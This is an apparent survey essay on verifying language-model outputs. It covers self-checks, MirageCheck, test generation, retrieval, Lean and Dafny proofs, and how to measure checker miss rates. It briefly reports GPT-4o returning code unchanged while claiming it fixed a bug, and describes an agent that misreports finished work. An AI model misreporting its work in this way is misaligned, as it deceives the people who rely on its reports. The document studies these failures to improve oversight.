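*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early remedy. A single model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in the draft, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

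The third step has several versions. In the "joint" version, the model answers the questions with the draft still in its context. In the "factored" version, it answers each one in a separate session that doesn't contain the draft, so it can't copy the error.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, which is long out of date. On questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", 17% of the names in its drafts were right. The share rose to 29% with the joint version, 32% with the factored one, and 36% with a version that hid the draft but answered all the questions in one session.

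The method works because the narrower questions are easier. The model answered about 70% of them correctly, so it often gave the right birthplace for a person it had put on the wrong list.

Much of the improvement came from deleting names. The average draft had 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones, and the best version left 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong. If the check only removed names, it kept 64% of the right ones and 23% of the wrong ones, which makes Λ in the Odds Law about 2.8.

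The wording of the questions mattered a little. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's claim to the model. On a harder set of lists, 19% of the names were right with yes/no questions, compared with 22% with open questions. That set had only 55 lists, so the difference is weak evidence, but it fits some examples in which ChatGPT agreed with a claim whether it was right or wrong.

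For biographies, comparing the answers with the draft helped more than hiding the draft while the model answered. The share of correct facts was 55.9% without a check, 60.8% with the joint version and 63.7% with the factored one, which hides the draft. It rose to 71.4% when the model also had to say whether each answer was consistent with the draft. Evidently the model didn't always act on a contradiction unless it had to look for one.

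A model that has wrongly learned that someone was born in New York will give that answer in any session. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about specialised fields such as engineering, where Chain-of-Verification can confirm wrong answers unless it has outside data.

Andrade and colleagues use a similar order of steps to judge agents. Their judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a successful run should involve. It then reads the run alongside those expectations. All 14 judges caught more failures this way. GPT-4.1 mini went from catching 40% of failures to 65%, and GPT-5 from 78% to 87%. Most judges also rejected a few more successful runs.

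### Solving again repeats the error

The simplest way to hide an answer from the checker is to have it solve the whole problem again and compare the two answers. In VeriMap, Jin and colleagues did this with wrong answers from all six models. The second attempt produced the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. When they scored 1,503 of the second attempts afresh, 8.3% were right.

The model accepted about 90% of wrong answers when it checked them by solving the problem again, compared with 71% in the ordinary self-check, where it was shown its answer.

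To test whether the models were making too little use of the images, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one they could find in the same collection. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Changing the image therefore affected verdicts on right answers almost as much as verdicts on wrong ones. A similar image may show the same disease, so some of the repeated acceptances were probably reasonable. Marking the relevant part of the image or cropping to it didn't measurably help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

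Giving the models a fact that settled the question did help. Five of them judged claims about whether a region of an image lay in the left or right half, or in the upper or lower half. With no position given, their verdicts were correct 48.3% of the time, counting unusable replies as failures. Accuracy was 44.3% when they were told the region's position along the irrelevant axis, such as its height for a question about left and right, and 57.3% when they were told its position along the relevant axis.

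Even the last figure is low, because a model that knows how far across the image the region lies only has to compare that number with the midpoint. So these models had trouble both seeing the region's position and drawing the conclusion from it.

### Contrast, Measure and Bind

Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck to address both problems. It rechecks only the answers that an ordinary self-check has accepted. It gives the model something narrower to look for, then bases the verdict on what the model finds.

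Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pale patch, and the question is which lung it is in. The model answers "the left lung", and its self-check accepts this. In a new session, without seeing its first answer, the same model answers "the right lung". MirageCheck then goes through three stages, each in a fresh session.

- **Contrast** receives both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "Is the patch on the same side of the image as the tip of the heart, or on the opposite side?"
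- **Measure** receives the image and this question but neither answer. It reports that the patch is on the opposite side, and the system records that observation.
- **Bind** receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without the image or any sign of which answer came first. The tip of the heart normally points to the patient's left, so Bind chooses the right lung.

Bind hasn't selected the original answer, so the system withdraws its acceptance of that answer. If Measure had reported the same side, the original answer would have stood. The rival answer only helps decide what to look for and doesn't count as a vote.

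The narrower question helps here because it avoids a likely mistake. X-rays usually show the patient's left on the viewer's right, which is easy to forget when naming a lung but doesn't matter when comparing two things within the image.

### What MirageCheck gained

Jin and colleagues tested the method on six models and five question sets, for a total of 30 combinations. The strongest competing method was their version of Andrade and colleagues' two-step method, in which the model records its findings before it receives the proposed answer. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

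| Check | Wrong answers accepted, averaged by model | Averaged by collection | Balanced accuracy, averaged by model | Averaged by collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 71.0% | 72.9% | 55.2% | 55.5% |
| Findings first, then the answer | 59.4% | 58.9% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 39.5% | 59.8% | 61.2% |

The two kinds of average cover the same 30 combinations and should be equal, but they differ and the paper doesn't explain why. MirageCheck's miss rate was therefore either 14.6 or 19.4 points lower than the strongest competitor's. Both sets of figures rank the methods in the same order.

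MirageCheck also withdrew many correct acceptances. The averages imply that it accepted 62% to 64% of right answers, while the ordinary check accepted 81% to 84%. But balanced accuracy rose, whereas withdrawing acceptances at random would have moved it towards 50%, so MirageCheck was not just stricter. It is still a weak check. If half the original answers were right, about 60% of the answers MirageCheck accepted would be right, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary check.

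On MedXpert-QA, a collection of expert-level questions, the method was stricter but not more accurate. Its miss rate was 42.2%, compared with 56.4% for the strongest competitor, but its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 51.8% compared with 52.5%. None of the methods did much better than guessing on these questions.

On another collection, PMC-VQA, Jin and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute, withdrawing an acceptance whenever a second attempt gave a different answer. This lowered the miss rate only from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. A plain second attempt would therefore have repeated at least three quarters of the errors that MirageCheck caught. False rejections rose from 14.8% to 31.4%.

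The method seems to need all three stages. On part of the PathVQA collection, the full version missed 53.0% of errors. It missed 72.4% without Contrast, and 68.8% with only Measure or only Bind removed. Balanced accuracy fell from 58.3% to 53.5% without Contrast and to 54.6% without Measure. The paper gives both 54.6% and 45.4% for the version without Bind.

Hiding the answers accounts for some of the benefit, but as with Chain-of-Verification, more of it seems to come from asking a narrower question and making the model use the result. Showing Measure the two competing answers raised its miss rate by 3.0 points. Telling Bind which answer was the original raised its miss rate by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

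MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer. Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts on two of the collections. MirageCheck missed 55.8% of errors, and the vote missed 76.0%. However, they ran the nine verdicts at temperature zero, so the verdicts were probably nearly identical, and the comparison shows little about the value of nine varied checks.

### Five rounds of feedback

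Five rounds of revision with ordinary self-checks as feedback lowered the models' average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. When Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with MirageCheck, starting from the same answers, accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost unchanged from the start.

The checker's verdicts improved far more than the answers did. Among questions that a model first got wrong, the share on which the checker accepted a wrong answer at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. But the models rarely replaced a rejected answer with a right one. The verdicts would probably be more useful in a system that passes rejected answers to a person or a better model.

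The results also varied between models. With MirageCheck, MedGemma's checker accepted wrong answers more often on three of the five collections. On PathVQA, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 66.7% to 82.9%.

### Features the model cannot see

A narrower question helps only if the model can see the relevant feature. If it can't make out a hairline fracture, Measure will produce a guess no matter how Contrast words the question. Andrade and colleagues likewise found that weak visual perception caused many of the failures that remained after they applied their own method.

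The rival answer can also be wrong. If the pale patch on the X-ray is a fold of skin, it isn't in either lung, but Bind still has to pick one of the two answers. Contrast looks for differences between the answers, so nothing prompts it to check an assumption they share.

### Noticing what is missing

Chain-of-Verification takes its questions from the draft, so it can remove a wrong name but won't detect a missing one. *Grading the Graders* (2026) distinguishes correctness, meaning that every item in an answer meets the condition, from completeness, meaning that the answer leaves nothing out. A checker can establish correctness by going through the answer item by item, but it can't establish completeness that way, because omitted items aren't there to check.

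People also find missing material hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and one model-written explanation of whether someone had acted wrongly. Participants said whether the explanation's reasoning contained an error. Some explanations were sound, and others had one planted flaw. Six models then did the same task.

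| Explanation | People who reported an error | Flaws detected by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, so not every undetected omission would mislead someone. But Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in explanations the six models had written without planted errors.

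Repeating the check did little for omissions. The team ran it five times on each of 50 explanations with a missing step. A single run caught 28.4% of the omissions. If the runs had been independent and the omissions all equally hard to notice, at least one of the five runs would have caught 81% of them. Instead, at least one run caught 42%, and all five missed the other 58%. In the same test, every run caught every contradiction.

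Asking the checker specifically what is missing helps it catch more omissions, but it also raises more false alarms. When asked a general question about errors, the checker caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. When the prompt described the kinds of error to look for, it caught 79% of omissions and still wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. When the prompt specifically targeted omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

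Suppose a checker reads 100 complete explanations and 100 with a step missing. With the prompt that lists kinds of error, it accepts 80 complete ones and 21 incomplete ones. With the prompt about omissions, it accepts 50 complete ones and 10 incomplete ones. The second prompt catches 11 more omissions but rejects 30 more complete explanations. Almost any text leaves something out, so a model told to find a gap can usually find one.

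A judge can also decide what an answer should contain before reading it, as in Andrade and colleagues' two-step method. In the shopping task, a judge that had already written down "compare the prices" could detect that the agent never did so. This only helps detect omissions of items the judge listed in advance.

### Checkers that each examine one aspect

A longer answer can be wrong in many ways, so it may help to give each checker one aspect to examine. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, built 20 checkers from two small models. The checkers differed in what they examined, such as the logic or the units, and in how they worked, such as going step by step or trying extreme cases. For each subject, the team selected a suitable group of checkers and chose whichever of 16 answers received the most approvals.

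They compared each group with its best single checker, run as many times as there were checkers in the group. On 300 general-knowledge questions, the group did better for all four answer-writing models, but only by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On 100 graduate-level science questions, it did better for three models, by 1, 3 and 8 points, and 6 points worse for the fourth. Differences of that size on 100 questions could easily be chance. The groups also combined two models and several methods, so some of the gain may come from that variety rather than from examining different aspects.

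Counting approvals may be the wrong way to combine such checkers. In one example from Lifshitz and colleagues, five checkers read a wrong maths solution. One had to check the unit conversions, and it approved because the problem had none. Its approval counted as much as a verdict on the whole solution. Rejecting an answer when any checker finds a fault avoids this but, as usual, also rejects more correct answers.

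Grading can also be divided by criterion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models grade texts against lists of criteria, either one criterion at a time or all at once. They also used Jev, a different kind of model that returns only probabilities, and picked out 84 of its most confident errors. On those errors, the language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time when judging one criterion at a time and 96.8% when judging the whole list. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have done so about half the time.

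Human graders disagreed about most of these items, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. Still, it isn't surprising that splitting the list made no difference, since the models answered the same questions about the same texts, only in separate calls.

Judging criteria separately might prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 essay-grading models for this effect. In one comparison, the models showed a stronger effect than some groups of human graders. In another, no model showed a stronger effect than the more affected of two human graders. It is therefore unclear how serious the problem is.

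We have more reason to expect checkers to miss different errors when each sees different evidence. In one task from *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that handle everyday errands, the agent has to reply to an email, send a text message, close some reminders and sign both messages "Love, Clara". A program tests whether the agent sent exactly one reply in the email thread. Language models separately compare the database changes with a reference solution, compare the agent's final report with a reference report, and check the instructions. An agent that does everything right and then misreports it would pass the database check and fail the report check. The benchmark wasn't designed to measure how much the four checks overlap.

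*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that judges given a list of criteria tend to ignore whatever isn't on it. If the list for checking an email leaves out tone, a rude reply could pass.

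## Checks by execution, outside evidence and formal proof

A narrower question helps a checker make better use of the evidence it has. If that evidence doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, the checker needs new evidence, such as the result of running a program, a passage from a reference work or a formal proof. Early studies of self-correction found that models rarely fixed their reasoning without outside feedback.

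The bound from Guo and colleagues depends only on the evidence, so rewording the question can't get a checker past it. More evidence can loosen the bound but never tighten it, because the best possible checker could always ignore what was added.

How much outside evidence helps depends on whether it catches errors in the judge's blind spot. The earlier judge, with 12 of 100 errors in its blind spot, left 15.7 errors after two passes and 12.8 after three. Suppose tests replace the second pass and catch half of all errors, including half of those in the blind spot. After the judge's first pass and the tests, 15 errors remain, only slightly fewer than the 15.7 left by two passes of the judge. But only 6 of the 15 are in the blind spot, so another pass by the judge reduces the total to 7.8. If the tests catch none of the 12 but still catch half of the other errors, the same three checks leave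 13.8 errors, slightly more than the 12.8 left by three passes of the judge alone.

### Running the program

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the second-highest distinct score in a list. The model's function sorts the scores and returns the second from the top. It correctly returns 80 for 70, 80 and 90, but for 80, 90 and 90 it returns 90 instead of 80. A judge reading the code might overlook ties on every pass, but a test with 80, 90 and 90 as input and 80 as the expected result will fail.

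Running the code gives the actual result, so the checker doesn't have to work out what the code does. But someone still has to choose the inputs and the expected results. The faulty function passes if no test includes a tie, or if the model that overlooked the word "distinct" writes the test and expects 90.

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) took 212 changes that people had made to open-source projects, replaced each with a model's version and ran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o's versions passed in 124 cases, but passing did not guarantee that a change was correct. In some of the faulty changes, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged while expressing confidence that it had fixed the bug. Tests that had passed with the bug in place would pass again on the unchanged code.

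For the second problem, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a faulty program misleads the model that writes its tests. They collected wrong solutions to programming tasks and kept, for each task, the one that failed the fewest reference tests. Five models then wrote tests for these programs in two settings. In one, the model saw only the task description, in a fresh session. In the other, the conversation already contained the faulty program, as if the model had just written it. A fault counted as caught if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

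The models caught 25% of the faults when they worked from the description alone and about 14% when the faulty program was in the conversation. Both figures are low partly because the faults were chosen to be hard to find, but the comparison is fair because both settings used the same programs.

In a related comparison, adding the code to the description lowered the catch rate by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Then removing the description lowered it by only another 1.9 points on average. When the models were given the code, they evidently based their judgments of correct behavior mostly on it.

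Prompting the models to check their tests with Chain-of-Verification didn't solve this. The catch rate was still 13.4 points lower than with the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests this way, compared with 4,374 from the description, but caught fewer faults.

The tests did reach the faulty code, running more than 95% of the lines in most settings. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behavior less than the other tests did, yet they caught more faults. Many of the other tests must therefore have triggered the fault and still passed, because their expected answers were wrong.

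This makes coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, a poor guide when the code is buggy. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage can be a moderate or strong predictor of how many bugs a model's tests catch, but only when the model writes them from correct code. Tests written from buggy code can have high coverage and still miss the bug. In one of its examples, a Java comparison returns false whenever two pieces of text are stored as different types of object, even if they contain the same characters. A test based on such code can treat false as the correct result.

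Writing the tests first, in a separate session, is an easy improvement. When Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately made the task descriptions vaguer, tests written from them still caught 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults on one set of tasks than tests written from the full description and the code. But hiding the code doesn't help if the model misreads the description the same way twice. Even without seeing the code, the models missed three quarters of the faults, and the study doesn't show how many of those misses came from misreadings rather than untested inputs.

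### Looking things up

A checker can test claims about the world that running code can't settle, such as where a politician was born, by searching for sources that support or contradict the answer. If a model has wrongly learned that Hillary Clinton was born in New York, a biography that gives her birthplace as Chicago will contradict that answer.

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of mathematical problems, and AI systems have produced solutions to many of them. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. A judge could read such a solution repeatedly, find every step correct and still not discover that it had already been published, because that information is only in the literature.

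The 32 solutions aren't a random sample, so the 14 don't give a general rate. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds an earlier paper. The other 18 solutions may be new, or the earlier work may use different terms or be in a journal that nobody searched.

A checker that relies on sources has to decide whether to accept claims that no source mentions. Suppose an answer contains 100 wrong claims, of which the available sources contradict 60, repeat 10 and don't mention 30. If the checker accepts everything the sources don't contradict, it will miss 40 of the wrong claims. If it accepts only what they support, it will miss 10, but it will also reject every correct claim they don't mention. Those 10 are especially hard to catch if the generator learned them from the same sources, because the search will then appear to confirm them.

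These figures assume the checker reads the sources correctly. If it misreads a tenth of the contradictions, it lets through another 6 errors. Such a misreading spoiled Rovai's satellite counts, and the VeriMap models often reached the wrong verdict even when given a fact that settled the question. Retrieval therefore works best when the source needs little interpretation, such as when it states a date or birthplace outright.

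### What a proof checker decides

A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer can check it against the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs. Given a precise statement and a proposed proof, the checker checks whether the proof derives the statement from its assumptions.

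The checker has almost no blind spot on that question. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Persuasive-sounding reasoning doesn't help an error get past a proof checker, as it can with a judge.

Proof checkers are programs, though, and can have bugs. Lean has had at least one "soundness" bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a proof of something false. Running several independently written checkers is a good defense. When Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, six checkers accepted their proof of 17.4 million lines of Lean.

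Using more proof checkers won't help detect a statement that differs from what its author meant, because they all check the same statement. Novaknown calls this mismatch the most common way to fool a checker. The risk was small for the Riemann proof because Lean's shared library contained a definition of the hypothesis that people had reviewed before the proof existed.

Other proofs match what their authors announced less closely. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such code, warns that AI-written proofs need further tests before anyone relies on them. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, the post counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

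One of those papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is an impressive corollary from the paper, but not the conjecture itself. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorems, and the post suggests that some of the formal versions were unfinished. The 13% therefore measures how often "comes with checked code" would mislead a reader, not how often the theorems are false.

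OpenAI later withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, as one would expect if formal checking catches such errors. But even if the code made no difference, there would be at least a one-in-five chance that all three would lack it.

### Programs proved to do very little

The same gap exists in software. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer can state conditions that a function's result must meet, and a verifier tries to prove that the result always meets them. If the programmer states no such conditions, the verifier still checks other things, such as whether the function eventually stops, but it may accept a function that returns the wrong answer.

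In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs with a method from an earlier study, then looked at what the verifier had been asked to prove.

| Problem set | Programs the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any condition on the result | Accepted programs with a condition that refers to a separate specification |
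|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

The last column makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because a condition can be useful without referring to a separate specification. The column before it is stronger evidence of the gap, since about nine in ten accepted programs had no condition on the result at all. The method's prompt put the examples of correct behavior in statements that Dafny assumes are true during the proof and tests only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues conclude that the method worked as designed and that the acceptance rate was the wrong way to describe it.

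They then tested their own system, which requires every program to have a condition that refers to the specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or problems elsewhere in the system could explain some of these failures, but overly weak specifications are a likely cause.

Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. The verifier will accept a function that always returns 0, even though the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Running the verifier again won't catch the error, but testing the specification can. Vempaty and colleagues describe an existing method that turns the condition into a small program and runs it on results known to be right or wrong. If the program accepts 0 for this list, the condition is too weak.

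A specification can also exclude inputs that the program should handle. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model's formal specification required k to be smaller than the number of distinct items in a list, although the task also allowed k to equal that number. A proof based on that specification would be valid but would not cover the case where the two are equal.

A model that overlooked "distinct" in the task about scores could also leave it out of its specification. It would then prove, correctly, that the function always returns the second score from the top. Separately written programs inherit faults from a shared specification in a similar way.

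### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Specifications are easier to get right when the property they state is simple. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes, so they need no expected result for each input. Their weakness is that they leave many inputs untried, since even a 20-byte file can take about 10⁴⁸ forms.

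The project turned each fuzz test into a formal statement about all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. The proofs show that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

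Trying to prove these statements exposed errors that years of fuzzing had missed. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of these errors. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

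The proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, whereas many formal projects leave a gap between what they verify and what runs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Claude rewrote parts of a software toolkit in Lean and found bugs that led to 16 proposed fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that a proof about a rewritten model applies to the real program only if the two behave alike.

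Anthropic's proofs also depend on a model, in this case of the machine. They assume that the RISC-V processor and Linux environment behave as described, and they cover neither larger inputs nor the parts of a library that the fuzz tests never call.

They also don't show that a program's output is right. The faulty score function would pass a no-crash proof, since returning 90 instead of 80 doesn't crash anything. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers errors like this, where software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them because they rarely cause the failures those tools check for. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

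When a program has a written standard, a proof can go further and check the program against it. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Such a proof would rule out code that runs smoothly but produces the wrong output, as long as the formal version of the standard is accurate.

### Errors in published mathematics

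Mathematics has also long relied on repeated checks of one kind, with experts reading a proof for mistakes. The classification of finite simple groups was unusually hard to check this way. It lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetries such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

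In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete version that Lean had checked. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

A more serious one affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report a problem in a published proof of the theorem and say they proved it a different way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

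An expert reader can easily miss a gap in the proof of a true theorem, because nothing that follows from the theorem will look wrong. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is justified, however plausible the conclusion. If an agent can't supply a missing step, either the paper has a gap or the agent isn't capable enough, and someone has to work out which. Here the new proof established that the theorem was true, but it took a separate explanation to identify what was wrong with the old proof.

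### What these checks cost

Running a test usually takes far less computation than asking a large model to read the code again. Most of the computation goes into writing the tests, which takes at least one model call. Konstantinou and colleagues' safer method, which writes the tests in a fresh session with only the task description, adds little computation because that session has less to read than one that also contains the program. Checking claims against outside sources usually takes more computation than a plain second pass, because the checker has to search, read the sources and compare them with each claim.

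Formal proof takes much more work. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Another review pass would only have to read the instructions. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days and 13 million lines to write the first complete formal proof of the theorem, whose first published proof was 129 pages long.

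These costs are still low by past standards. Formally verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took experts 20 person-years. Checking a finished proof also requires no further model calls, and the proof remains valid until the code or the statement changes.

However, an expensive attempt may produce nothing. Vempaty and colleagues' system had an end-to-end success rate of 7.8% on one set of problems, using a model that several newer ones have since surpassed. A system that delivers only what it can prove falsely rejects every correct program it fails to prove.

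The errors that remain after all three kinds of check tend to be in the part that connects the check to its purpose. This is the expected result for a test, the choice and reading of sources for a search, and the formal statement for a proof. It is often far shorter than the work being checked. No one has read all 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof, but a mathematician can read the definition it relies on. Spending a few minutes comparing a formal statement with the original question, or an expected result with the task description, may therefore catch an error that another full pass over the output would miss.

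## Measuring what a checker misses

Repeating a check measures how consistent its verdicts are. A spell checker that accepts "form" for "from" will accept it every time, so a second pass won't reveal the error. To find out how many verdicts are wrong, someone has to determine which outputs are wrong by other means, such as an answer key, a test program or a careful reader.

### Steady verdicts

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 language models choose the better of two answers at temperature zero, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They swapped the order of the answers to see whether the models favoured a position, and repeated the comparisons three to five times with 16 of the models.

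Two judges in commercial use gave almost the same verdicts every time but had a marked position bias. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. Their position biases were 0.192 and 0.125, on a scale where an unbiased judge scores 0 and one that always picks the first answer scores 0.5. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but right only about half the time.

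Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable than Qwen, at 0.977. But on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, Gemini agreed with the answer key 96% of the time and Qwen 65%, so anyone choosing between them by repeatability would have picked the less accurate model.

Verdicts may vary little even at a higher temperature. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), language models judged whether circuit designs met their specifications. Three commercial models judged each design five times at temperature 0.7, and 93–94% of designs got five identical verdicts. Taking the majority verdict left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 percentage points.

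A more informative test is to edit the output and check whether the verdict changes as it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used some edits that should affect the verdict and others that should not. Judges that scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after harmless edits scored only 0.319 for responding to edits that mattered.

### Two verdicts on each error

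Running a checker twice is useful when the right answers are known. Han proposes collecting the generator's own wrong outputs on tasks that a program can score, such as code with unit tests, and running the checker twice on each. The results give the correlation between the two verdicts, which determines how quickly extra passes lose their value. Here is an invented example with 200 wrong outputs.

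| | Second pass accepts | Second pass rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First pass accepts | 36 | 25 |
| First pass rejects | 23 | 116 |

The 400 verdicts include 36 + 36 + 25 + 23 = 120 acceptances, so the miss rate μ is 0.30. Both passes accepted 36 of the 200 errors, or 0.18. The correlation is

(share accepted twice − μ²) / [μ(1 − μ)] = (0.18 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.43.

If the misses had been independent, about 18 errors would have gotten through both passes, half the actual number. With only 200 errors, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.57, a range that still rules out independence.

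The wrong outputs have to come from the generator that the checker will work with, because another generator's errors may be easier or harder to catch. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can't, in general, be carried over from one agent to another. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker on the outputs of the model in training, since the checker's errors change as that model improves.

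The share of errors that the checker always misses is much harder to estimate. At least two different explanations fit the table above exactly. In one, the checker always accepts 15.5% of the errors and accepts each of the others with probability 0.17. In the other, it accepts each error in one half with probability 0.6 and always catches the other half, so it has no blind spot.

| Explanation | Accepted on one pass | Accepted on two | Accepted on ten |
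|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% always missed | 30% | 18% | 15.5% |
| None always missed | 30% | 18% | 0.3% |

More verdicts per error would separate these two, but errors that the checker accepts almost every time (α just below 1) are harder to distinguish from a true blind spot. Han simulated one checker that always accepts a tenth of the errors and another that accepts them 97% of the time. With five verdicts per error, the two looked nearly the same, because the second checker has an 86% chance of accepting such an error all five times. With 50 verdicts, its chance of accepting the error every time falls to 22%, and Han's method could tell the two checkers apart.

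Han knew of no one who had measured the correlation for a real chain of checks. Someone who plans to use five passes can avoid the problem by collecting five verdicts on each error and counting how many errors survive all five, without needing to know how many would survive a thousand.

### Mistakes in the answer key

If the answer key wrongly marks a correct output as an error, a good checker will accept that output on every pass and appear to have a blind spot. In Mahmud's tests, most of the 12 models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one generator. All of these apparent misses came from three designs whose logic was correct and which had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. After he removed the faulty items, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's bugs.

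When errors are rare, a few labelling mistakes can distort the measured miss rate considerably. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the checker misses 10 of them and accepts every right output. If a human annotator finds all 100 errors but also marks 2% of the right outputs as wrong, those 18 outputs are counted as errors the checker missed. Its measured miss rate is then 28/118, or 24%, instead of 10%.

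*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a way to correct for annotator errors if their rates are known. The correction assumes the annotator and the checker make mistakes independently. If both overlook the same errors, the annotator will label those errors as correct and the checker's miss rate will look too low.

### Planted errors

Planting errors avoids most labelling problems, because the experimenter knows what was changed. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the experimenters changed a 2.25× speed-up to 2.5× in one part of a research manuscript but left it as 2.25× elsewhere.

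A checker can catch that error by noticing the contradiction, but an author who had miscalculated the speed-up might have repeated the wrong figure throughout, leaving no contradiction to notice. Planted errors can therefore be easier to catch than natural ones. Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports that Harlan Mills proposed planting defects in programs to estimate how many real ones testers had missed, and that John Musa objected that planted defects are much easier to find.

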